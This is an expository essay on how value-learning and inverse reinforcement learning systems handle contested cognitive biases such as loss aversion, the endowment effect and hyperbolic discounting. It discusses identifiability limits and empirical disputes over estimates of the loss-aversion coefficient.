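# Contested Cognitive Biases as Tests of Value Learning

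## What a value learner does and what makes a bias contested

Value learning means inferring what a person values from their choices, judgements or other behaviour, so that an AI system can act on those values. People make choices all day, so there is plenty of evidence, but some choices show what a person wants and others are mistakes they would gladly take back. A system that learns from choices has to tell these apart. The distinction is often uncontroversial. For example, nobody thinks that a shopper who adds up a bill wrongly values the wrong total.

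A contested bias is a pattern of choice for which researchers dispute whether it exists as described, what causes it, or whether it is an error at all. Well-known examples are loss aversion, the endowment effect, hyperbolic discounting and preference for the status quo, which psychologists and economists have argued about for decades. A system that watches people for long enough will see all four, and what it infers from them depends on which side of the argument its designers took, knowingly or not.

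### From choices to a reward function

The main technical approach is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a numerical score to what happens, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL works in the opposite direction, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In value learning, the reward function is the learner's numerical model of what the person wants.

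How accurate that model has to be depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an engineer who only wants a machine to copy an expert can tolerate an inferred reward that misses the expert's real intentions, provided the copying improves. Someone who wants to know the expert's goals needs a reward that captures those intentions.

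To infer what people want from what they do, a value learner needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions. This assumption is called the behavioural model, or in some papers the planner. An example from Steinhardt and Evans's post on how IRL goes wrong shows how much it matters. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the behavioural model assumes she has full knowledge, the learner has to explain why she set out for a closed café, and infers that she wanted a walk. If the model allows that she might not know the opening hours, the learner can infer from the same action that she wanted a drink.

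The simplest behavioural model is perfect optimality, but real people are too erratic for it, so researchers usually add noise. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, without always choosing the best:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows towards infinity it becomes perfectly optimal. In a problem with many steps, the value of an action includes the reward it leads to later. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers one justification for the Boltzmann formula, which follows if the modeller assumes only that the person settles for "good enough", falling short of the best available reward by some average amount. A larger shortfall gives a lower β.

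For example, suppose a man drinks either tea or coffee each morning. Tea is worth 2 to him, coffee is worth 1, and β is 1. The formula gives tea a weight of exp(2), about 7.39, and coffee a weight of exp(1), about 2.72. He therefore picks tea with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. With β = 3, the probability rises to 95%.

A learner does this calculation in reverse. It sees him choose tea on 73 mornings out of 100 and solves for the gap in value, which is 1 if it assumes β = 1 and a third if it assumes β = 3. The assumed β changes the strength of the inferred preference but not its direction, because for any positive β the better of two options gets more than half the choices. The learner must therefore rate whichever drink he picks more often as the better one.

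That last property is harmless for tea and coffee but causes trouble elsewhere. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. A learner that allows only for random error cannot represent a mistake that someone makes nearly every time, so it can predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes noisy rationality in general on the same grounds. It argues that people depart from the optimum systematically, and it includes loss aversion and framing effects among the departures.

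Skalse and Abate's analysis suggests that very mild errors in a learner's model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the reward it infers. In their setup, a person's real decision process, g, turns their true reward function, R*, into behaviour. The learner assumes a different process, f, and settles on a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*), so R_h under the wrong model reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. Because the fit is perfect, nothing in the data shows that the model is wrong, yet R_h may be far from R*.

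Simulations support the same conclusion. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a learner that knew which irrationality a simulated person had with a learner that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationalities. In one grid-world example, a person who looked at most four steps ahead walked to a nearby reward because the other reward was too far away to see. The Boltzmann learner had to infer that the nearby reward was not much worse than the distant one.

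### Four effects, and the reference point

Three of the four contested effects involve a reference point, the level from which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. It is often what the person has now, but expectations and comparisons can change it. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) mentions an employee who gets a raise and experiences it as a loss because everyone else got a bigger one.

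Loss aversion is a tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Suppose a friend offers you a coin toss in which you win $15 on heads and lose $10 on tails. Many people would refuse, although the bet is worth $2.50 on average and the sums are small compared with most people's savings.

The endowment effect is the tendency to demand more to give something up than one would pay to get it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe an economist they knew who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle before the auction price rose to $200. He occasionally drinks a bottle, but would neither sell one at $200 nor buy another at that price.

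Preference for the status quo is a tendency to keep an arrangement already in place. For example, a woman inherits her great-uncle's shares and keeps them for years. If he had left her their value in cash, she would have bought bonds.

Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight a person gives to a reward drops steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When day 30 arrives, the person takes the $100 instead of waiting. Making a plan and later preferring to drop it, without having learned anything new, is called time inconsistency.

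Kahneman and colleagues treat the endowment effect and status quo bias as manifestations of loss aversion. If this causal claim is right, a value learner has one bias to model instead of three. But a learner that assumes the claim will extend any error about loss aversion to the other two biases.

### What researchers disagree about

Arguments over these effects tend to conflate three questions: whether the pattern occurs reliably, what produces it, and whether it is an error judged by the person's own aims rather than by an economist's idea of good sense.

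Lanteri and Carabelli, in *What is Behavioural Economics Like?*, noticed a muddle in the literature on loss aversion and the endowment effect. Even critics had called the two effects robust and well documented, but Lanteri and Carabelli asked whether they were genuine preferences or mistakes of judgement. Repeating an experiment can show that a pattern exists, but not whether the participants would want help getting rid of it.

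German retirement is a good test of this because administrative records clearly show that workers tend to retire at the official Normal Retirement Age. Reck and Seibold (2021), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, treat that age as a reference point, so people who work past it feel they are losing leisure that was due to them. In their model, a person chooses as if maximising ordinary satisfaction minus a penalty for falling short of the reference point. To judge how well off the person is, Reck and Seibold multiply the penalty by a number π. Setting π = 1 respects the feeling of loss as a real preference, and π = 0 dismisses it as a bias.

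π appears in the formula for welfare but not in the equations that predict when people retire. The records can therefore show how strongly workers respond to the official age without determining π, even though the policy advice depends on it. Suppose the government pays people more for each year they work past the Normal Retirement Age. If workers respond to that age because of a bias, they are retiring too early, and in the simulations even a very large subsidy can leave them better off by correcting this. If their response reflects a preference, they were already deciding well, and too large a subsidy distorts their decision and lowers welfare.

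Knowing the cause of a choice helps more, but it doesn't settle whether the choice is a mistake. Kahneman and Tversky asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator. When the calculator cost $15, 68% said yes, but only 29% of a second group did when it cost $125. Kahneman and Tversky hesitated to call this difference an error, even though the saving and the drive are the same. Saving $5 on a small purchase may be more pleasant, and if that pleasure counts, nobody has made a mistake. But the pleasure might fade once the shopper noticed that she wouldn't make the same effort to save $10 on a $200 item. So even when a real feeling explains a choice, people can still disagree about whether that feeling should count and whether it would survive reflection.

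They also distinguished two meanings of "value". Decision value is how much an anticipated outcome attracts or repels someone at the moment of choice. Experience value is how good or bad the outcome is when it arrives. Describing a lung cancer treatment by its death rate instead of its survival rate can change what patients choose, but it is unlikely to change what they then go through. Because the wording changes only decision value, it seems fair to call its effect a mistake. Thinking of a payment as the price of insurance instead of as money lost, however, probably does change how the payment feels. A learner that observes only people's choices gets information only about decision value.

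### Overriding a value, entrenching a mistake

A learner can misclassify a choice by treating a value as a mistake, which overrides the person, or by treating a mistake as a value, which entrenches the error.

When an effect depends on a reference point, acting on a classification of it can produce behaviour that seems to confirm the classification. Suppose the owner of the Bordeaux hands his cellar over to an AI system, which classes his reluctance to sell as a mistake and sells the bottles at $200 each. If he was in fact attached to those bottles, he has lost something he cared about, and his later behaviour will not reveal it. He was never willing to buy at $200, so he does not buy the wine back, and the system can take his inaction as contentment. Now suppose the reluctance was a mistake but the system classes it as a value. The system keeps the wine, and each month without a sale adds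 another observation in favour of the wrong conclusion.

*Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should be aligned to, mainly addresses the risk of entrenchment. It argues that raw preferences often reproduce the failures that people say they want to escape. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a case in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last one. After six days of observing her relax, a learner that assumed noisy optimality assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. An assistant acting on that inference might well have cleared the paper from her calendar. A second learner, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

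Learners should not lean towards finding biases, because they may mistake a real preference for one. *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018) reports an example from an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the smoker example. You promised to clean the house, a friend invites you to a party at the last minute, and you go. You may have gone out of weakness of will, or because you value living for the moment. An assistant that blocked the invitation would protect your plans in the first case, but in the second it would keep you from an evening you wanted.

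### Why arithmetic slips are easier

A shopper who picks the more expensive of two identical phone contracts because she added up the fees wrongly poses little difficulty. She switches once she sees the correct sum, and she, the shop and the learner's designer all accept the same standard. Her errors also tend to vary in direction, favouring the more expensive contract on one day and the cheaper one on another, so a learner with a Boltzmann model can treat them as noise and still rank the contracts correctly. Contested effects push choices in the same direction every time, so more data makes a learner with the wrong behavioural model more certain, as it did during Alice's first six days.

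Showing people an inconsistency in their choices does not always resolve it either. Kahneman and Tversky asked two groups to choose between the same pair of programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the programme with a guaranteed result, but only 22% did when the same outcomes were described as deaths. People who saw that their own two answers conflicted were puzzled. They wanted to be consistent, but they still wanted to give both answers. Kahneman and Tversky compared such effects to perceptual illusions rather than errors of calculation. Nearly everyone agrees that the wording should not matter, but it is unclear which answer, if either, shows what the person values. In the Bordeaux and coin toss cases, people do not even agree that there is a mistake.

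This leaves the designer of a learner without a settled way to tell which choices are mistakes. The designer could write a long list of known biases into the behavioural model, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such a list is only as good as current knowledge of human rationality, and that an omission leads to wrong inferences. For contested effects, the designer must first decide whether they belong on the list at all. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with training language models on human feedback, assumes that people hold true preferences which bias may obscure. That assumption is workable when everyone agrees on what counts as bias. But for the man who will neither sell his wine nor buy more, it does not determine whether his true preference is the one he shows as an owner or the one he would show as a buyer.

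## Why choices alone cannot show which patterns are mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner cannot infer both a person's reward function and a behavioural model from their choices without further assumptions, even if it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. A designer who cannot settle which patterns are mistakes therefore cannot solve the problem just by having the learner infer the behavioural model from choices instead of fixing it in advance.

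In their setup, the behavioural model, or planner, takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. A planner–reward pair fits a person if the planner, given that reward function, returns the person's actual policy, but a great many pairs fit the same person.

### One choice, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. A woman holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, although he has been playing very confidently. She can call or fold, and she calls. Suppose that calling is worth $50 to her on average and folding is worth nothing. Every pair in this table predicts that she calls:

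| Reward for calling and for folding | Planner | What an assistant maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 0 (she wants money) | Picks the higher reward | Win her money |
| −50 and 0 (she wants to lose money) | Picks the lower reward | Lose her money |
| 0 and 0 (she wants nothing) | Calls, whatever the reward | Anything at all |
| 1 and 0 (she wants to do whatever she does) | Picks the higher reward | Copy her play, errors included |
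| −1 and 0 (she wants to avoid whatever she does) | Picks the lower reward | The opposite of what she would do |

The second row is the first with two signs changed. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats any reward function R the way p treats −R. So −p(−R) = p(R), and the two changes cancel in every hand. If the woman sometimes misplays, the flipped pair predicts the same misplays.

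The third row leads to their general theorem. A planner that ignores its reward function and returns the woman's policy matches her behaviour when paired with any reward function, so her behaviour rules out none of them. This also means that no policy is safe for an assistant, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

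Another, less strange explanation for the call is that the woman wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help to test this, at least for someone who already assumes she is pursuing some goal competently. But watching more hands cannot distinguish the flipped pair from the original, because both imply the same choices in every situation.

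IRL researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, does no harm because it changes neither a person's best choices nor the ranking of outcomes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes another ambiguity that remains even when the learner knows the planner. Suppose each situation carries a bonus that the person collects on entering and gives back on leaving. The bonuses cancel, so the learner cannot infer them from behaviour. Observing the same person in enough different environments can remove some ambiguities of this kind, but not the one about planners, since the flipped pair also makes the right prediction in each new environment.

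### Why the simplest explanation need not be the sensible one

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference would solve the learner's problem. They measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Their argument starts from the fact that a program can recover the policy from any fitting pair with one short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. The shortest fitting pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But adding a few symbols to that program produces the "wants nothing" pair, in which the planner returns that policy and every reward is zero. That pair is therefore about as short as a fitting pair can be, and similar constructions work for the last two rows of the table. Flipping the signs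 of a sensible pair also takes only a few symbols, so the sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They cite the anchoring effect, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify how strong the effect is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and between individuals, and that a new argument can change one person's judgements.

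This part is a conjecture with weak support. If people really do produce their behaviour by pursuing goals with a messy planner, a sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. The same style of argument would also count against physics, because a "law" that merely lists everything that ever happens fits the evidence too. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature.

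This objection doesn't rule out the sign-flipped pair. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest, its opposite would be only a few symbols longer, and differences that small depend on the programming language. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting running time as well as length, and sketched a proof that the degenerate pairs still do well. They also considered requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex. That excludes the degenerate rows of the table, but not a new degenerate pair that uses one method for half of all situations and another for the rest.

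### Two accounts of a refused bet

A designer can rule out the flipped pair by assuming that people are at least fairly good at getting what they want, an assumption hardly anyone would dispute. Contested biases are harder to resolve because both explanations seem sensible.

Take the coin toss that pays $15 on heads and costs $10 on tails, and a woman who refuses it. Perhaps she values avoiding losses, so that losing a dollar matters twice as much to her as winning one, and she has decided correctly. Or perhaps she values only money, and she errs by doubling the loss when she weighs up the bet. Either way, the bet gets the same score:

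½ × 15 − ½ × 2 × 10 = −2.5

The 2 in the formula is lambda, the loss-aversion coefficient, or the weight on a loss relative to an equal gain. Lambda belongs in her reward function if she values avoiding losses, and in her planner if she is making a mistake. *Human irrationality*, by Chan, Critch and Dragan, includes a simulated person whose loss aversion is in the planner, which replaces each reward r with a distorted version f(r) that gives losses extra weight. They note that this is equivalent to planning rationally with f(r) as the reward.

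Observing more bets of the same kind cannot show which of the two accounts is right. Under both, she accepts a 50-50 bet when the possible win is more than twice the possible loss. A thousand observations might show that lambda is 2.0 rather than 1.9, but each observation is equally probable under both accounts, so it doesn't change their relative odds. This is true even if she chooses with random error, because both accounts put the same scores into the Boltzmann formula. Preferring the simpler account doesn't help either, because both use the same number, just in different places.

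The difference matters when an assistant acts for her. If it takes 100 such bets, it can expect to win $250, which is a good result if she values only money. But if losses matter to her twice as much as equal gains, and she feels each result separately, the assistant can expect to leave her worse off by the equivalent of $250.

### Unlimited data and better prediction

Paul Christiano (2015) reached a similar conclusion without a theorem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner's task is to find any reasonable representation of roughly what that person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thought it was still wide open.

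His reasoning depends on what the inferred values are for. If a system only has to match a human expert, it can aim to predict what the expert does as accurately as possible. But to do better than the expert, it has to identify which parts of the expert's behaviour to drop. Predictive accuracy can't help with that, because a perfect predictor reproduces the expert's mistakes along with everything else. He therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

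Christiano accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving, where people behave roughly rationally, but he doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also thought that progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it. This matters for contested biases because there may be no fact about whether the woman's lambda belongs to her values or to her planner.

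### Learning biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) started from the impossibility result and asked how few assumptions a learner needs. They simulated demonstrators moving around small grids where some squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal. Of the other five, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and two discounted hyperbolically in different ways. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The learner's planner was a neural network trained on 8,000 demonstrations.

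They first assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. This was not enough, because a consistent minimiser still looks just like a consistent maximiser. They then added to this assumption in two ways. In one version, the learner knew the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks and could study how the demonstrator planned in them. In the other, it knew no rewards but began with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, on the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal.

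To score each version, they let it plan with the reward function it had inferred and measured how much of the available true reward it collected:

| What the learner assumed | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Planner unknown, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Planner unknown but close to optimal | 86.4% |
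| Planner unknown, no assumption of near-optimality | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Christiano's point with experimental results. The version in that row predicted the demonstrators' moves on new maps better than any other, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. For the optimal demonstrator, its predictions were right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-optimal planning.

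Shah and colleagues described their findings as mixed, because a neural network plans only approximately. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward and the learned planners about 87%. They judged that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their detailed results suggest that this depends on how noisily the demonstrator chooses. For a hyperbolic discounter who chose without random error, exact planning with the wrong assumption of near-perfect rationality recovered 96%, more than the learned planners did. When the same discounter chose noisily, exact planning recovered only 48%, and both learned planners did much better.

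Neither of their additions would settle the dispute about the refused bet. Starting from near-optimal planning favours the account in which the woman makes no mistake, so loss aversion counts as a value by default. To supply known rewards for some tasks, someone would have to say, for some of her bets, whether her reluctance reflects what she wants, which is what researchers dispute.

### When a bias helps and when it hurts

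Two years later, *Human irrationality* examined how much a learner could infer if it did know the right planner. It found that a learner can sometimes infer more from irrational people than from rational ones. In a simulated merging task, a driver who planned well ahead behaved much the same whether or not he cared about speed. A short-sighted driver swerved off the road to overtake if he strongly valued speed, and merged normally if he didn't. To identify the right reward function out of four, a learner got almost none of the information it needed from the driver with the longest planning horizon, and about half from the driver with the shortest.

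Ordinary random error can help for the same reason. How often the tea drinker chooses coffee shows how strongly he prefers tea, whereas a perfect maximiser would drink tea every morning, however slight his preference.

In small, randomly generated decision problems, all but one of the irrationalities that Chan and colleagues tried could, at some strength, make behaviour more informative to a learner than perfect rationality did. The exception was the bias modelled on loss aversion. The benefit also depended on knowing the bias. A learner that mistook a systematic bias for noise could end up further from the truth than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. A learner that knew the kind of bias but not its exact strength often did much better.

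The experiments used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so there is nothing to check an inferred one against. Experimenters could ask participants what they want, but they would have to make an assumption about how biases affect the replies, and they would not notice if it was wrong.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, then asked how accurate the planner has to be. They confirmed that a tiny error in the planner can make the inferred reward badly wrong, in line with Skalse and Abate's analysis, but their example needed a demonstrator built to mislead. Under a smoothness condition, they found that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the gap between the assumed and the real behaviour. Roughly, the condition holds if raising the reward for chocolate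 never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Tests with simulated biases and with real people playing a lunar landing game supported the optimistic result.

This helps anyone improving a planner that is already nearly right, but it helps less with a contested bias, because the rival planners differ greatly. Given a reward function that counts only money, a loss-averse planner refuses the coin toss that a planner without the bias accepts. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a single reward function, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

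### Attention and foresight

More recent work gives the planner a specific psychological theory. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who cannot attend to everything. The driver forms a simplified picture of the road, C, containing only some of the objects on it, and then plans perfectly as if that picture were complete. The probability of each picture is:

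P(C) ∝ exp(value of acting on C − number of objects in C + bias)

The bias term can make a driver more or less likely to notice a certain kind of object. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for example, may tend to ignore ice. The value-learning system infers the bias from how the person drives.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice, and gave the data to an ordinary IRL learner that could explain the route only by noise, heavier discounting or a liking for ice. The learner fitted the behaviour poorly. When it imitated the driver, it wandered, sometimes missed the goal, and mostly used one of two ice patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often. In this case, choices did help to distinguish a mistake from a preference, because a driver who has not noticed the ice does not plan for a skid and so behaves differently from one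 who likes ice.

This partly answers the impossibility result. It works because the learner considers only a few kinds of planner and reward, and a rich enough reward function could still reproduce the driving. The two accounts of the refused bet have no such difference in consequences unless someone adds a theory of why the woman doubles her losses. Banerjee and colleagues also gave their method the true reward function and had it estimate only the bias. It recovered the biases about ice and traffic cones well but did worse on parked cars, since the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers attend to them regardless. In more realistic traffic scenes, it needed about 12 minutes of driving from each driver. It estimated biases only for simulated drivers.

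Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Their model gives each person one reward function but lets the number of steps they look ahead change with the situation. It correctly predicted participants' next action 65% of the time in the crossing task and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard IRL method with unlimited foresight.

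A model that copied participants without inferring any reward did even better, at 69% and 79%, so prediction alone cannot justify the split into foresight and reward. Kim and colleagues say that many pairs of foresight and reward fit the choices, and that the learner has to assume something about planning. They also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaires. More anxious participants varied their foresight less, but the correlation was weak and lost statistical significance after adjustment for task score. On the highway, more impulsive participants changed their foresight more when a car was near. This link was stronger, although retraining the model gave rather different estimates of that change. Questionnaires are still the right kind of check because they provide evidence about the planner that does not come from the choices.

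### What could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a normative assumption, a belief about the planner or the reward function that no amount of observation can supply. One way to add such an assumption openly is to assume a limit on how badly people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses declared limits of this kind to infer a set of possible reward functions instead of a single guess. In the coin toss example, if the woman values only money, refusing costs her $2.50 on average. A designer who declares that people never give up more than $1 on such a choice rules out the possibility that she made a mistake, but a $3 limit leaves both explanations open.

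Other kinds of evidence can help, but each needs an assumption to connect it to values. Suppose the woman says the next day that she regrets refusing the bet. Her regret is evidence that the refusal was a mistake only if it reflects her values better than the refusal did. A complete policy includes everything she would say, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers her statements too. A planner that produces misleading regrets is as easy to construct as one that produces misleading choices.

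Similarly, she might refuse the toss herself yet approve when an adviser accepts it for her. If her values are the same in both cases and only her biases differ, the gap between what she does and what she approves of suggests a bias. But approving a bet from a distance may also distort her judgment, for example by making her forget how unpleasant a loss feels. Hyperbolic discounting produces a similar gap between people's plans and their later choices.

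Facts about cognition can show that a person never properly considered an option. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper who cannot judge a cheaper product on its merits buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't account for this concludes that she values flashy packaging. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a learner that asks people to attend to considerations they neglected and demonstrate the task again. The learner then uses a separate β for each consideration, set high for those it asked about and low for the others. With this method, the learner gains more from a second batch of demonstrations than from a larger first batch, provided that people show their values more clearly when they are paying attention.

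Looking inside the decision process would be even more direct. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two procedures their poker player might follow. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. Both lead to the same call, but reading the procedures shows that she wants the money only in the first. With a human brain, someone would first have to establish which signals represent the chance of winning.

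People often agree about each other's mistakes, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, and a learner might acquire some of these from labelled examples. That could work well for anchoring, since almost everyone would agree that a social security number should not affect the price of chocolate. Labellers would disagree about the woman who turns down the coin toss, and the learner would adopt the view of whichever group its designers had asked.

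## Loss aversion

Experts could not settle how to label the refused coin toss either. Psychologists and economists dispute whether loss aversion is a mistake, how strong it is, and whether most people show it. A learner needs to know how strong the effect is to predict which bets someone will refuse, and what an assistant should do about the refusals depends on the effect's cause.

### The value function

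Loss aversion is part of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people respond to gains and losses from a reference point instead of to their total wealth. A common form of the value function is:

v(x) = x^α for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for a loss (x < 0)

When the exponent α is below 1, sensitivity diminishes as amounts grow, so going from $0 to $100 matters more than going from $1,000 to $1,100. Every loss is multiplied by λ. If α = 1, value is linear, and λ alone makes losing a dollar count differently from winning one.

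In the theory, people can also weigh probabilities unevenly. A 50-50 bet to win G or lose L is worth w⁺v(G) + w⁻v(−L), where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights a person gives to an even chance of winning and an even chance of losing. If the weights are equal and value is linear, the person accepts whenever G/L is greater than lambda. Only bets that mix gains with losses can reveal lambda, because in a choice between two losses it multiplies both sides and cancels out.

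The most famous estimate of lambda is 2.25. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, trace it to a 1992 paper in which Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between lotteries with no money at stake. Finance researchers have used the number in simulations ever since.

### How large is lambda?

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), the published version of that meta-analysis, is the largest attempt to replace the famous number. It pools 607 estimates from 150 articles and puts the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The median in the 2021 version was lower, at 1.69, because some very high estimates pull up the mean. About 94% of the estimates were above 1.

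Other researchers have pooled the evidence differently and found much less loss aversion. In 2018, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart fitted the same model to the raw data of 17 articles and got an average lambda of 1.31. In 2025, Yechiam and Zeif re-analysed Brown and colleagues' data in *Loss aversion is not robust*, looking at lotteries that had equal-sized gains and losses and did not appear in order of size. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) report in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that lambda for these lotteries was only 1.07, not significantly different from 1.

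Much of this disagreement is about how experimenters ask the question. They often show people a list of bets with the same gain and increasing losses, such as winning $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, calculate that someone who answered this list at random would get an average lambda of 3.47. Nearly every bet on the list is favourable, so a careless refusal counts as loss aversion. A value learner that estimated lambda from the point where people stop accepting bets would likewise mistake noise for a strong preference.

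Estimates of loss aversion also depend on the range of bets offered. In *How to make loss aversion disappear and reverse* (2015), Walasek and Stewart found loss aversion when gains ran up to $40 and losses only to $20, but not when gains and losses had the same range. Chen (2026) notes in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* that they could move the estimate from below 1 to well above 2 by changing the ranges. One explanation is that people judge an amount by how it ranks among the amounts they have seen. If losses stop at $20 and gains reach $40, a $20 loss is the worst possible, while a $20 gain is middling. A learner that watches daily life can't balance the ranges as an experimenter can, so it may mistake the effect of the offers a person happens to get for part of that person's character.

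*Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) defended the effect with five samples totaling 17,720 people. Critics had complained that most of the evidence came from students, for whom the sums were large. The new samples included more than 3,000 millionaires, and some of the stakes were only a few euros. People were loss averse at every level of knowledge and experience. In one task, 360 car buyers could accept or reject coin tosses that paid €6 or cost between €2 and €7.

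Zeif and Yechiam then repeated the tasks online. With the original amounts, only 23% of participants accepted the even bet, to win or lose 6, and the average lambda was 1.46. The order of the bets explained part of this, since lambda was 1.59 when losses grew steadily but 1.32 when the bets were shuffled. In the next study, they also spaced the losses evenly around the gain, from $4 to $8, and 51% accepted the even bet, with an average lambda of 0.92. In their five studies with balanced bets in random order, 2,001 people showed no loss aversion for small amounts. Lambda rose to 1.16 for losses averaging $40 and 1.54 for larger amounts such as $100.

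Results are similar for small bets with real money. Zeif and Yechiam (2025), in *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating*, offered 400 online workers an even bet of less than a dollar, and 80% took it.

Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, replied that accepting or refusing even bets is the wrong test. Suppose someone is indifferent to an even bet, but gives a weight of 0.5 to the chance of winning and 0.4 to the chance of losing. Each dollar lost must then count 1.25 times as much to her as a dollar won, so she is loss averse, but the lower weight she gives to losing offsets this. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon used a longer series of choices to separate loss aversion from probability weighting, and found lambdas between 1.25 and 1.45 among 266 students in Rotterdam. Multiplying the stakes by 200 made little difference.

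Their reply is limited because all the stakes were hypothetical. They also say that the two weights are usually close on average, so uneven weights explain individual results better than they explain the averages in Zeif and Yechiam's studies. Still, a learner that ignores probability weights could overestimate or underestimate an individual's lambda.

These disagreements are large enough to change a decision. Suppose a woman can take a 50-50 gamble to win $150 or lose $100. With linear value and equal weights, it is worth 75 − 50λ to her, so she should accept if her lambda is below 1.5. The estimates lie on both sides of that line:

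| Source of the estimate | Lambda | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 25 graduate students, 1992 (median) | 2.25 | −37.50 |
| 607 estimates (mean) | 1.955 | −22.75 |
| The same 607 estimates (median) | 1.69 | −9.50 |
| Balanced bets with $100 stakes | 1.54 | −2.00 |
| 17 articles, re-estimated from raw data | 1.31 | +9.50 |
| Re-analysis, equal-sized and unordered lotteries | 1.07 | +21.50 |
| No loss aversion | 1 | +25.00 |

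The balanced bets are probably the best guide to how people weigh losses when nothing else makes them more likely to refuse. They suggest that a designer who builds in a lambda of about 2 for everyone overstates loss aversion, especially for small sums.

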